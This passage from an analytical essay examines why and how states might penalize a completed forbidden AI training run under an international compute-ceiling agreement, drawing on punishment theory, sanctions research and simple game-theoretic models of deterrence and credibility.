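Primoratz observes that Feinberg explains what punishment expresses without justifying punishment. Someone could accept every function Feinberg lists and still ask why anyone should suffer for the sake of expressing something. Wringe argues in *Are There Expressive Constraints on Incarceration?* that these functions make little sense without an audience, because people disavow an act to someone and clear a suspect in front of someone. He concludes that the audience is mainly the community whose law the offender broke. If so, upholding a rule cannot be wholly separate from informing people. But an act that needs witnesses,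 such as a wedding, need not be done to inform them.

Wringe also mentions a possible defence of expression without an audience, though he thinks it requires a large philosophical commitment. A person can disapprove of something in silence, but a group has no private mind, so it is more plausible to say of a group than of a person that its attitudes consist in what it does. This seems reasonable for states acting together. If forty governments privately deplored the training run but did nothing about it, it would be hard to say that they had rejected it as a group.

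### Why words might not be enough

The parties could condemn the run in a joint statement and do nothing more. *Norm expressivism and punishment in International Relations* (Baciu, 2025) gives some support to this option. Baciu studied what delegates said about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the UN Security Council and General Assembly between February 2022 and March 2023. She argues that such denunciations can reinforce the international legal order even without a trial, because they assign responsibility and help create paths to later accountability. But her evidence consists of the speeches themselves, and many of the governments that denounced Russia were also imposing sanctions on it, so the case cannot show what the speeches would have achieved alone.

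The philosopher Jean Hampton's account of punishment gives one reason to want a material penalty. She thought that a crime seems to show that the victim is worth less than the offender, and that punishment cancels this evidence. The legal philosopher David Luban describes this as "administering an expressive defeat to the wrongdoer", in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Seminar on Punishment* (2014). Breaking a treaty can similarly make the states that kept to it look foolish. If the violator keeps its model and faces only protests, it keeps its whole gain, which was 60 in the invented figures used earlier, and this would suggest that the ceiling bound only those naive enough to obey it.

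Another reason is that words and conduct can conflict. If the parties denounce the run and then sign a contract to use the model, their denunciation is not their settled view. To avoid this conflict, they must treat the violator differently. This usually harms the violator, but the harm is incidental. Bagnoli notes that suspending or expelling a state from an organization changes its rights and authority within the group as well as its reputation, as when the Council of Europe expelled Russia. Suspension from the body that runs an AI agreement could condemn the violator with very little harm to its citizens. The need to match words with conduct therefore supports a loss of standing more clearly than it supports heavy economic damage.

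Some philosophers doubt that condemnation has to take the form of punishment. In *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, Chau (2016) objects that Christopher Bennett, who defends the expressive view, has not shown that punishment is the only adequate symbol of how wrong a crime was. The parties to an AI agreement could instead hold a public inquiry or pay for many more inspections. These measures would cost the parties more than the violator, and the expense would act as a costly signal, making their resolve easier to believe.

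The size of an adequate penalty partly depends on what people are used to. Wringe worries that in a society with a taste for harsh punishment, only harsh punishment would convey serious disapproval. Similarly, if trade embargoes were the normal response to broken treaties, suspending a violator's voting rights would look like excusing the violator. States therefore have a reason to agree on a scale of penalties before anyone breaks the ceiling, so that a mild measure has a recognized meaning.

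Primoratz raises a harder problem for anyone who values punishment only for its effect on the public. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as much, it would be "folly or cruelty ever to hang a man in person". Primoratz points out that a sham would also satisfy people's anger or teach them a moral lesson, as long as they believed in it. If the parties to an AI agreement announced a chip embargo but secretly let the shipments through, other states would take the same warning from it as from a real embargo while the secret held. But the parties would not be upholding the ceiling, because they would still be treating the violator as before.

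### Reaffirming rules and refusing to profit

Wilson and Yao (2018), in *International Sanctions as a Primary Institution of International Society*, apply the expressive idea to states. They write in the English School tradition, which sees states as members of a society with shared rules. They argue that states use sanctions to reaffirm the most basic of these rules and to stigmatize violators. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so the harm those states accept indicates which rules they care about most. Wilson and Yao reserve the term "international sanctions" for measures that states impose collectively through an international organization, and report that 15 of the 23 uses of such sanctions between 1990 and 2013 responded directly to the aggressive use of force.

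Of their examples, North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, comes closest to a completed violation. The UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1718, which affirmed that nuclear proliferation threatened international peace and restricted trade in weapons and luxury goods. More tests followed, and the Council widened the sanctions several times up to 2016. Wilson and Yao treat the support of Russia and China, which are typically cautious about sanctions, as evidence of a strong consensus against proliferation. That support is good evidence that the great powers agreed, but weaker evidence that condemnation was the purpose, because the Council also wanted to stop further tests and keep materials from the weapons programme. Wilson and Yao concede that the great powers largely decide which rules count as basic.

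A state can also reject a violation by refusing to profit from it. This extends the "clean hands" argument that states should not supply goods to those who will do wrong with them. In *Russia's Blood Fossil Fuels*, Gümplová (2022) discusses the philosopher Leif Wenar's view that dictators steal the oil they sell from their people, so buyers help pay for repression and countries should ban the trade by law. She applies his argument to Russia, which earned about €62 billion from fossil fuel exports in the first two months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But she doubts that accusing buyers of complicity will persuade them, because consumers have little choice about how to heat their homes and governments can say they traded with Russia to encourage reform. She prefers to appeal to a legal duty to respond to grave breaches.

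Complicity arguments need some adjustment when the violation is already complete. A firm that sells chips to the violator after the training run has not contributed to that run, though it may contribute to the next one. A firm that pays to use the forbidden model is more like someone who buys stolen goods. It profits from a completed wrong, and its payments make breaking the ceiling more worthwhile. Refusing to buy demands nothing of the violator and would make sense even if no other state were watching.

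### Violators that seem too important to punish

Bagnoli's "sanctioner's dilemma" arises when the harm from punishing a serious violation seems too great to accept. In the four versions she describes, sanctions may hurt a state that imposes them, damage cooperation among states generally, cause famine in the target country, or inflame tensions that spread beyond its borders. The first two arise when the violator is strategically important, perhaps because of its natural resources or economic influence.

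Bagnoli thinks the usual advice, to spare a violator when punishing it would do more harm than good, leads to a paradox, because a violator that can retaliate strongly enough gives everyone else a moral reason to obey it. She compares states facing such a violator to a person who must condone something immoral or see something worse happen. That person may sensibly give in, but has still acted on reasons that the threatener imposed. When a group of states lets off a powerful violator for fear of retaliation, Bagnoli says, "It is that state that rules, and not the coalition".

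Bagnoli's comparison works best when the violator threatens retaliation, but some harms of sanctions involve no threat. If the violator made most of the world's supply of a vital medicine, other states might hesitate to cut off trade because patients would suffer, and that would not be submission. Bagnoli also does not conclude that a group must always punish. She wants senders to think of themselves as policymakers building a shared order, prefers renewed diplomacy to isolation, and holds that sanctions are justified when relations are beyond remedy. She does identify a loss that a list of trade losses would omit, namely the group's authority to decide which rules apply.

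This dilemma would be normal under an AI agreement. If only a few states could train the most advanced models, every likely violator would be strategically important. A successful violator might also be better able to retaliate than before the training run. A group that planned to punish only when it had little to lose would therefore hardly ever punish an important violator.

### When norms survive violations

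The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that a crime weakens the rule it breaks if nobody responds to it. As Primoratz explains it, shared moral feelings are strong because nobody contests them. A crime shows that someone does contest them, so the other members of the community have to react together to reassure themselves. Durkheim believed that punishment works mainly on law-abiding people, who would otherwise lose confidence in the rule. Charles Manning, a scholar of international relations whom Wilson and Yao quote, said something similar about states: "the less your indignation, the less my self-restraint".

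Experimental evidence from individuals supports this. Bagnoli cites a 2002 study by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which cooperation flourished when people could punish defectors at their own expense and broke down when they could not. She adds that the result does not predict how states behave, because states seldom punish at a loss to themselves.

But many international norms have survived violations that nobody punished, so Durkheim's account is too simple for states. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) find that a norm is likely to weaken when the violator and its supporters reject its core claims. It tends to stay robust when they dispute only how it applies to a particular case, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. An earlier paper, *Things we lost in the fire*, drew this distinction between a norm's validity and its application.

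The violator in the training case might deny that the run took place, or admit it but claim that inspectors miscounted the computing power or that the treaty exempted safety research. With any of these replies, the violator would still accept that the ceiling exists, and its original secrecy suggests that it knew others would object. The ceiling would be in more danger if the violator announced that no state had the right to limit another's models, and other states agreed.

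A penalty could push the violator towards this more dangerous reply. In the recent cases that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, challengers turned against a norm itself because they thought the procedures of international institutions were unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. If the parties punished the violator without hearing its evidence about the computing power, they might turn a dispute over counting into a dispute over whether the ceiling should exist. A hearing before the penalty would reduce that risk.

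These findings also suggest that punishment matters more after some breaches than others. The ceiling could probably survive an unpunished violation by a weak state that denied everything, but it might not survive open defiance by a powerful state, even if sanctions followed. Penalties seem likely to matter most between these extremes, when other states have not yet decided whether to treat the run as a breach or as a precedent to follow.

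### Double standards and defiant targets

Critics object that selective punishment discredits the rule it is meant to support. The Security Council failed to agree on proposed sanctions against Myanmar in 2007, Zimbabwe in 2008 and Syria in 2017, and Doxey found that UN condemnation was also highly selective during the Cold War. Selectivity weakens the argument that sanctions support a norm more than the argument that violators deserve punishment, because the rule that a penalty affirms depends on who else is penalized. If the parties punish forbidden training runs by their rivals and overlook those by their allies, they uphold the rule that rivals must not train large models.

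A few failures to punish need not do this much damage. States that lack the votes or the means to punish a friend can still say publicly that it broke the rule, and can decline to buy what the violation produced. A group can no longer claim to be upholding the ceiling once it stops acknowledging its friends' violations.

The target may also reject the condemnation. *The Efficacy of Targeted Sanctions in Enforcing Compliance with International Law* (Hofer, 2019) examines how states respond to stigma, which marks a state as a wrongdoer and sets it apart from the group. Hofer uses three categories from the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen. A state may accept the label and change its behaviour to rejoin the group. It may accept the rule but deny having broken it. Or it may take pride in the label and try to stigmatize its accusers in return.

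Hofer argues that stigma succeeds only if the target wants to belong to the group, is ashamed of what it did and accepts the sender's right to judge it. Powerful states find stigma easier to resist. Inconsistent punishment makes resistance more likely, because leaders may conclude that the sender is punishing their country for what it is rather than what it did. They may then refuse to comply with anything, and their resentment can last for years. A state that had just trained the world's most capable AI model might well feel more pride than shame, and tell its citizens that jealous rivals wanted to hold the country back.

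This happened to some extent with the UN sanctions imposed on Yugoslavia in 1992. Wilson and Yao cite research that judged them effective in stigmatizing Slobodan Milosevic's government. But Galtung (1993), in *Economic sanctions – social and economic effects*, reported from conversations in the region that the sanctions had united the population. Even the democratic opposition, which disagreed sharply with the government about violence, thought they were unjust and based on a misreading of the war. Both assessments can be true, since foreign governments can regard a regime as an outcast while its own citizens do not.

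A violator's defiance defeats a penalty meant to make it repent, but is less damaging to one meant to uphold the ceiling among the remaining parties, because they can go on treating the run as a breach whatever the violator thinks of them. The greater danger is that other states side with the violator. In the 1990s, Muammar Qaddafi's diplomacy, particularly with other African governments, kept Libya from complete isolation despite UN sanctions over terrorism. A violator with a valuable model to share might win support more easily than he did.

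## Penalties as a warning to others and reassurance to those who comply

A government deciding whether to side with a violator may also be deciding whether to copy it, and will want to know what consequences it would face. Penalizing the first violation helps to show those consequences. This gives the state imposing sanctions a reason to punish even if the violator undoes nothing. Unlike retribution, this reason concerns future conduct, so a penalty imposed for it has failed if nobody's later conduct changes.

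Daniel Drezner doubted that symbolic aims explain much, but in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024) he names deterrence as one reason senders impose sanctions without expecting the target to change.

### Baldwin's several audiences

Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, lists what the United States wanted after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Besides forcing Iraq out, it wanted to keep Israel from intervening, win support at the United Nations, show possible allies that it was "determined but not trigger-happy", and discourage other governments from imitating Iraq. Baldwin thinks judging a policy only by its main goal is misleading when other goals also mattered.

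Sanctions sometimes matter more for their effect on others than for their effect on the target. According to a historical analysis in the CIA's archive, the League of Nations said it was sanctioning Italy in the 1930s to end the war in Ethiopia, but its real aim was to check Hitler by showing that collective security worked. Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway, so the sanctions did little to show that.

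Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that such sanctions, which some scholars would call merely symbolic, are attempts to influence other governments by changing what they think, just like a shot across a ship's bow. He also warns against comparing sanctions with an imaginary option of doing nothing. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States had already agreed to sell it 25 million tons of grain in 1980. Without an embargo, the United States would have gone ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record, and other states would have drawn conclusions from that too.

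A sanction can influence imitators even if its target doesn't change course, because the target still suffers a loss by refusing. Baldwin borrows an example from Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and his intended victim buys a bulletproof vest. The enemy wasted his money if the vest was cheap, but made a good investment if it was expensive, even though the bullet will never hurt anyone. Similarly, a violator might keep its forbidden model but spend heavily on replacing the chips it can no longer import, and other states can see that expense.

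Other states can also see when a violator suffered little. Suppose they had vaguely feared ruin, but an embargo barely hurt the violator because it found new suppliers. They would learn that they could bear the strongest penalty the sanctioning states could manage. A penalty can therefore reduce the harm other states expect to suffer for a violation, as well as increase it.

### The violator, its imitators and the states that comply

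The violator is often the state most likely to offend again, since it already has the engineers, the data centres and the willingness. If the senders permanently cut off all trade after the first run, the violator has little more to lose by starting another. Specific deterrence therefore favours a penalty that ends after a fixed time, or one that the senders can increase.

General deterrence depends on how much other states expect to lose if they commit the same violation. In the invented figures used earlier, a state gains 60 from a secret run and would lose 80 from the threatened sanctions. Suppose a state is sure that others would detect its run but thinks there is only an even chance that they would impose the sanctions. Its expected loss is 40, so it goes ahead. If seeing the first violator punished raises its estimate of that chance to nine in ten, its expected loss rises to 72 and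 it holds back. But if it also has an even chance of escaping detection, the expected loss falls to 36 and the run is worthwhile again, so punishing known violators cannot make up for poor inspection.

Assurance concerns states that would rather not cheat. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 to a state if the others keep to it and nothing if they don't, and that the state could gain 60 from its own run either way. It will comply as long as it thinks the chance that the others are complying is above 60 percent. If nobody responds to a breach and the state's confidence in the others falls from 75 to 50 percent, it will start a run of its own, because complying is now worth only 50 on average.

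Punishment is only one way to reassure a complying state. The other parties could also share defences against the new model or pay for more inspections, which might matter more to that state than the violator's losses. It must also believe that nobody will punish it while it complies. Punishing on weak evidence frightens innocent states as well as guilty ones, which is why the United States wanted to seem both determined and "not trigger-happy".

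### Why a sender might not carry out its threat

A promise to punish costs the sender almost nothing before anyone breaks the ceiling, and it may prevent a breach. After a breach, the promise has failed to deter, the harm is done, and punishing is expensive. A sender that thinks only about this breach will therefore let it pass. Potential violators can foresee this, so they may never take the promise seriously.

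The sender therefore needs a reason to punish that still holds after the breach, and the prospect of later violations can supply one. Let c be what punishing costs the sender, and n the number of states that might violate later, including the first violator if it might offend again. Let Δp be the amount by which the punishment lowers each state's chance of violating, and L the sender's loss from each later violation. Punishing is worthwhile if

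c < n × Δp × L

The right-hand side is the loss the sender expects to avoid. In an invented example, c is 2, n is 5 and L is 20. Five later violations would cause the sender a loss of 100, so punishing is worthwhile if it lowers each state's chance of violating by more than 2 percentage points. If only one state could commit a later violation, n is 1, and the punishment has to lower that state's chance by more than 10 percentage points.

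The condition leaves out the harm done by the first violation because punishment does not reduce that harm. A sender that cares only about future effects would therefore have no reason to punish a terrible breach that nobody could repeat, but might have a strong reason to punish a minor one that many states were tempted to copy. Anyone who finds this hard to accept probably also cares about whether violators get the punishment they deserve.

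Δp is the hardest term to estimate. It measures the difference this particular penalty makes, so it is close to zero for a state that would never have violated and for one that would violate regardless. It also shrinks if other states think they would be treated differently. For example, a government with powerful allies may learn little from the punishment of an isolated one.

Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, models a similar choice. One state decides whether to break a commitment it finds inconvenient, a powerful state decides whether to impose sanctions, and a third state, representing the rest of the world, decides whether to support them. The powerful state imposes sanctions if the violation would harm it more than imposing them would, counting any political damage from opposition. If the sanctions would also harm the first state more than compliance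 would, that state foresees them and keeps its commitment.

But in Thompson's model, a sender stops suffering from the violation once it imposes sanctions. This fits a continuing breach, such as an illegal tariff. A finished training run harms the sender whether or not the sender punishes anyone, so only preventing later losses can justify the cost of sanctions.

The cost of punishing a finished violation is easier to predict than the cost of coercion. *International Economic Sanctions* summarizes work by Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, who showed in 1992 that sanctions succeed only if the sender can bear their cost for longer than the target can resist. A sender that only wants to penalize a violation does not have to outlast the target. It can announce a two-year embargo and end it on schedule.

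### Reputation

A penalty deters later violators only if they learn something from it. Game theorists illustrate this with the chain-store paradox. A company has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The company could start a price war against the first rival to scare off the rest, but both would lose money. In the last town the company has nobody left to scare, so it will not fight. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the company will not fight there either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. If possible violators of an AI agreement came one after another, and everyone knew exactly what the sender stood to gain and lose, Δp would be zero.

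In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a little uncertainty changes the result. If rivals suspect that the company's owner might like price wars, even an owner who hates price wars has a reason to fight early to keep rivals unsure. Retribution can help a government that imposes sanctions in the same way. If other states suspect that it punishes because it thinks violators deserve it, as Nossal believes governments often do, they cannot count on it to stop when punishing no longer serves its interests.

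Thompson adds that punishing a violator can earn a state a reputation both as a defender of international law and as a tough opponent, two goals that states can rarely pursue together. Punishment may also please companies at home that complied with the ceiling.

The paradox also depends on everyone knowing which rival is last. States usually expect to deal with one another indefinitely, so a state that cheats today may lose cooperation for many years. Norman and Trachtman modelled customary international law as a prisoner's dilemma among many states, in which each gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. They found it plausible that self-interested states would comply under some conditions, depending on factors such as the value of cooperation compared with defection and the number of states involved.

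### Punishing those who fail to punish

Repeated dealings can also give states a reason to punish. Suppose the parties to an agreement treat a failure to punish as a violation. A party that stays out of an embargo avoids a loss of 2. If the others then exclude it from joint projects worth 1 a year for five years, it loses 5, so it will join the embargo even if it doesn't care about the ceiling. Thompson cites work by the economist Michihiro Kandori showing that such community enforcement can survive when players keep changing partners. In practice, someone also has to track who enforced the embargo and who quietly let shipments through.

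Another weakness of an embargo is the temptation to renegotiate. An embargo hurts both sides while it lasts, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the breach and start again. If everyone expects such a deal, nobody fears the embargo. Game theorists have suggested punishments that benefit the punishers. If the violator had to compensate the other parties before rejoining their projects, those parties would lose money by forgiving it early. This works only if the violator would rather pay than stay outside.

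Enforcers may also leave punishment to one another. Preventing a violation benefits every party, even those that did nothing to prevent it, so enforcement is a public good. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* analyses environmental agreements in these terms. Thompson calls the problem the "sanctioners' dilemma". It differs from Bagnoli's dilemma of almost the same name because each of Thompson's senders would prefer that another sender do the punishing.

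Using the earlier numbers, suppose ten parties share the loss of 20 from each later violation equally, so that each loses 2. Punishment is still worthwhile for the group if it lowers each state's chance of violating by more than 2 percentage points. For a single party bearing the whole cost of punishing, it is worthwhile only if the chance falls by more than 20 points.

*International Economic Sanctions and Third-Country Effects*, a study published by the Bank of Canada, finds that a third country benefits from not joining sanctions. By staying out, it also reduces the target's losses and increases those of the country imposing the sanctions. Punishment then costs more and probably deters less, because other states see that the violator has found another trading partner.

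A single large party may solve the problem if later violations would harm it enough to make punishing the violator alone worthwhile. Otherwise the parties need to act together. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) models how NATO members might enforce a norm against pressure by their strongest member, as when the United States pressed Denmark over Greenland. In the model, joint enforcement has a tipping point. Allies find it worthwhile to join if they expect enough others to act, and otherwise they all wait. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if the violator were the party the others most depended on.

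Third states can also raise the sender's cost by opposing the sanctions, perhaps because they suspect that the sender is using the breach as an excuse to weaken a rival. Thompson thinks international institutions reduce this political cost by clarifying the rule, establishing what happened and letting others examine the sender's motives. If half the sender's cost of 2 came from such opposition and a trusted inspection report removed that half, punishment would need to lower each state's chance of violating by only a little over 1 point.

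### When valuable relationships get in the way

Metanorms are norms about enforcing other norms. A strict metanorm would require states to punish friends and enemies alike, and to criticize anyone who did not. In *Punishing the violators*, Erickson (2019) examined how states used economic sanctions and arms embargoes in response to severe human rights abuse, conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorism. All four tended to attract sanctions, but sanctions were much less common than violations. A valued relationship with the target made a state less likely to impose them.

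Erickson concludes that states seem to accept such relationships as a limit on enforcement that would hurt the sender. But acceptance is hard to observe, because the pattern of sanctions would look the same if governments resented a sender for sparing its friends but thought complaining would do them too much harm. Either way, a state planning a violation has reason to ask how much the likely senders need its trade or support, and it may try to make itself more useful to them beforehand.

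Violations nevertheless remained rare, which suggests to Erickson that states have reasons to comply besides fear of material punishment. Lenient metanorms may even leave more room for persuasion and social pressure, because they preserve relationships. If so, the Δp of an extra economic penalty could be small for most states, and a sender should concentrate on the few that are seriously tempted to violate.

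### Sunk costs and tied hands

Potential violators cannot directly observe how much a sender cares about later violations, so they must infer it from the sender's actions. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their interests believable. They can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it.

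Sanctions on a finished violation can serve as a sunk-cost signal of the sender's resolve, but only if a less resolved sender would find them too costly to impose. Suppose again that five states might violate later, and that punishing the first run would lower each one's chance of doing so by 5 percentage points. A sender that loses 20 from each violation expects to save 5, so it will impose sanctions that cost it 2. A sender that loses only 3 from each expects to save 0.75, so it will not. Other states can therefore infer from the sanctions that the sender has a lot at stake. If the sanctions cost only 0.5, both senders would impose them, and other states could not tell them apart.

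Senders want the least expensive penalty that will make their concern credible. Baldwin gives the example of Carter's grain embargo, whose cost made Carter's concern about Afghanistan more credible than a diplomatic protest would have. A military attack would have been more credible still, but far too costly.

Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it. After the first run, a president might promise on television that the next state to break the ceiling will lose access to American chips. The promise does the president little harm if nobody breaks the ceiling again, but the president will be embarrassed if a state does and still gets the chips. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands also creates a greater risk of war.

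Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost. The sender must keep bearing instalment costs over time, as in a long embargo. It bears reducible costs at the start but may later recover part of them. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Joining an agreement can also make a threat more believable. Martin (2010) explains in *International Institutions* that institutions may work as commitments or as costly signals, in line with Fearon's distinction. A treaty that obliges its members to punish violators ties their hands, while an expensive inspection system is a sunk cost for the governments that built it.

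### Penalties that take effect automatically

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts Schelling's view that states could make their threats more credible by leaving themselves less room to back down. Automatic penalties apply this idea to sanctions. The parties to an AI agreement could decide that once inspectors certify a forbidden run, chip exports to the violator stop within thirty days unless a large majority votes to continue them. Nobody would have to decide to punish, and any party wanting leniency would have to persuade the rest. Free riding would be harder because every party would have the same obligation. Third states might also be less suspicious, since the parties would have chosen the penalty before knowing who would suffer it.

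*Serious About Sanctions*, in *The National Interest*, describes American laws requiring penalties against foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran or Libya. Supporters said sanctions would not work without such requirements, while opponents pointed to damaged relations with allies and inconclusive results.

The main drawback is a loss of flexibility. A breach may turn out to be an accident, or the embargo may begin just when the parties need the violator's help in a crisis. Mistakes can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that inspectors detect nine in ten forbidden runs but wrongly accuse one in ten compliant states, and that every accusation automatically brings a penalty of 80. A violator expects to lose 72 and a compliant state 8. The difference of 64 is slightly more than the 60 a violator gains, so cheating is deterred. If the inspectors wrongly accuse two in ten compliant states,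 a compliant state expects to lose 16. The difference falls to 56, and a state does better by cheating.

Officials can also avoid triggering an automatic penalty. When the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration declined to say whether this was a coup, because American law restricted aid to governments that took power in one. If a finding would start an embargo on a powerful state, inspectors might come under similar pressure to call their evidence inconclusive. The automatic penalty would then still have a credibility problem, because the state could doubt that it would be accused.

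The parties could make a small penalty automatic and leave anything larger to a vote. For example, they could suspend the violator's voting rights and new chip licences for six months. This would give the violator time to present its evidence, and the threat would be fairly credible because carrying it out would do the other parties little harm. For the same reason, other states would learn little from the suspension about whether the parties were willing to impose the larger penalty.

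## The case against penalties that will not change the target's conduct

Supporters can defend penalizing a violation that nobody expects to reverse on grounds of justice, condemnation, deterrence or reassurance. A sceptic may find the number of reasons suspicious, because a sanction with so many possible aims will nearly always seem to have achieved something, and its supporters need never admit that it failed. Meanwhile, it may lead the violator to put more effort into the forbidden conduct. It may also show other states that the penalty for cheating is bearable, or give the violator a reason to leave the agreement and expel the inspectors.

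### Adding purposes until one succeeds

Before the 1990s, the peace researcher Peter Wallensteen studied ten cases of comprehensive trade sanctions and found that the target made the changes the sender wanted in only two. Suppose a sanction has the same one in five chance of achieving any given purpose. If its supporters name five unrelated purposes, it has about a 67 percent chance of achieving at least one, even though naming more purposes does not make the sanction more effective.

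Wallensteen (2000), in *A Century of Economic Sanctions*, describes a "second-level defense" that governments and observers often fall back on, which is that the sanctions were successfully imposed. He prefers to ask whether the target met the sender's original demands within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. That test is clear, but any penalty for a finished training run would fail it before it was imposed, because the violator will almost certainly keep the model.

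Jones and Portela accept that sanctions have many purposes, but they object that scholars who added constraining and signalling to the list seemed to be rescuing sanctions from criticism, since every sanction sends some signal. They want analysts to identify all the purposes of a sanction, measure success at each one separately, and judge how much each matters. They reject Barber's fixed ranking but still think some purposes deserve more weight than others, and that this is partly a moral question. If sanctions rally the sender's population for war and bring its allies into line but leave the target's conduct unchanged, Jones and Portela would say that great powers had singled out a state for their own ends, and would not call the result a partial success.

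Purposes can also change after sanctions are imposed. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 to get it out of Kuwait, and later kept them to make it disarm. Britain and the United States then announced that they would veto any easing while Saddam Hussein was in power, which left him little reason to disarm. Having several purposes from the start can also lead to badly designed sanctions. Slides from MIT Seminar XXI, a course on foreign policy, list "too many purposes" as an old American problem. According to the slides, financial coercion needs clear demands and as much economic pain as possible, while denying a target strategic goods needs no demands and a level of pain that can be sustained.

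The best reply is for senders to write down their purposes in order of importance before imposing a penalty, and to say what would count as failure. After a secret training run, their first purpose might be to delay the violator's next run by a year, their second to keep every other party from starting one for five years, and their third to satisfy their own AI companies. If the penalty satisfied only the companies, it would have failed. But even if no other party started a run, the senders could not tell whether the penalty had deterred anyone. Jones and Portela consider it virtually impossible to verify how much one set of sanctions contributes to a norm.

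### Adaptation and rallying

Galtung's *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967) calls the usual idea of how sanctions work the "naive theory". It holds that sanctions make people poorer, and that poorer people turn against their leaders, who then give in. The paper drew on interviews with Rhodesian businessmen and African politicians in January 1966, two months after Rhodesia declared independence.

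Rhodesia had ways around its fuel shortage. Oil supplied only 27 percent of the country's energy, with the rest coming from coal and hydroelectric power. The railways were switching from diesel engines back to steam. In February 1966 a Johannesburg newspaper reported that cars were bringing in about 150,000 litres of petrol a day from South Africa and Mozambique, half of normal consumption by the paper's figures. South Africa and Portugal sympathized with the regime, and Zambia and Malawi feared for their own economies, so all four left gaps in the embargo.

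Political developments also contradicted the theory. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, displayed posters of determined Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts. White opponents of the government were mostly bankers, industrialists, lawyers, teachers and journalists. Galtung thought they lost prestige to the farmers, who would have to feed everyone in a crisis, and that this shift might strengthen groups that wanted more apartheid. Opponents also had no good way of finding out how many people agreed with them. Galtung concluded that the probable effectiveness of sanctions is "generally, negative", a verdict that the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes alongside several similar ones.

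Galtung saw something similar in Yugoslavia in the 1990s. People blamed the Security Council for their hardship, because its resolution was a more immediate cause than anything their own government had done. They also suspected that the sanctions were really meant to bring that government down. Serbia got around the sanctions by smuggling instead of making its own goods, and Galtung feared that the people this brought to power would do lasting damage.

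Later evidence on rallying is mixed. Survey experiments in Russia reminded some respondents of American or European sanctions before asking their opinion of the country's leaders. The researcher reports on the website Riddle that they answered no differently from respondents who were not reminded. The academic article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, adds that some groups withdrew support from the government and that respondents also thought less of the countries imposing the sanctions. A reminder is a weak test, though, because most Russians already knew about the sanctions and may have rallied earlier. *Who rallies round the flag?* (Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap, 2025) argues that American sanctions can increase Iranians' support for their government. Schneider, who compared sanctions from 1949 to 2023, suggests that Galtung's pessimism may partly reflect the poor record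 of sanctions during the Cold War.

The risk of rallying therefore varies between countries. Rallying does less damage to a sender that never expected the public to force its government to change course, as when the sanctions punish a training run that has already finished. But it could still make a second run more popular and silence the engineers or politicians who opposed the first. The danger is probably greatest when sanctions hurt everyone. Millar and Tilahun (2026) say in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* that sanctions often consolidate support for a regime when people see them as indiscriminate. Freezing the assets of the officials responsible gives the public less to rally against and spares most civilians.

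### When the target spends more on what the sender opposes

Sanctions can backfire even if public opinion doesn't move. *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints* (Kustra, 2023) models the target as a buyer who divides a limited income between ordinary goods and the resources needed for the disputed policy. Sanctions change the prices the target pays or its income, so it rearranges its spending. Once a training run is finished, the policy that matters is the next run.

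The result depends on whether the goods are substitutes or complements. Two goods are substitutes if a higher price for one makes the buyer want more of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes the buyer want less of the other, as with cars and petrol.

Suppose the violator has 120 to spend on computing for its next run and on imported fighter aircraft. Each costs 1 per unit, and the violator buys 60 units of both. The senders then ban aircraft sales, and smugglers charge 2 per unit. If the violator regards advanced AI and aircraft as alternative ways to be strong, it might cut its aircraft spending to 40, which now buys only 20 units, and spend the other 80 on computing, making its next run a third larger than it would have been without the penalty.

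Suppose instead that the second good is power equipment, and that each unit of computing needs one unit of it. The violator again starts with 60 of each. If sanctions double the price of the equipment to 2, the budget of 120 buys only 40 of each, and the next run is a third smaller. The senders doubled the price of an import in both cases, but the results were opposite.

Kustra applies this to the United States' ban on exporting luxury goods to North Korea, and thinks the ban could do harm. When it was imposed, a former State Department official said that nobody knew whether it would work, but that "it can't hurt". Dictators keep power partly by bribing supporters and partly by repression, so a leader who can no longer buy gifts may spend more on the secret police. An arms embargo could likewise push a state towards nuclear weapons if it made conventional ones relatively more expensive. Cutting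 the target's income usually reduces its spending on the disputed policy, but some rulers spend more on repression as the economy shrinks.

In this model, only sanctions that raise the price of the resources used for the disputed policy have a predictable effect. If computing costs 2 and the other good still costs 1, the violator buys 20 units of computing in the aircraft example and 40 in the power example, both fewer than 60. (Kustra sets aside the very rare goods that people buy more of when the price rises.) The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) similarly reports that sanctions in civil wars are most likely to succeed when they target military capability. According to the MIT slides, denying goods to a target is rarely possible because targets find other suppliers, with a partial exception for high-tech military goods from monopoly suppliers. Advanced chips, which few companies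 can make, come close to that exception.

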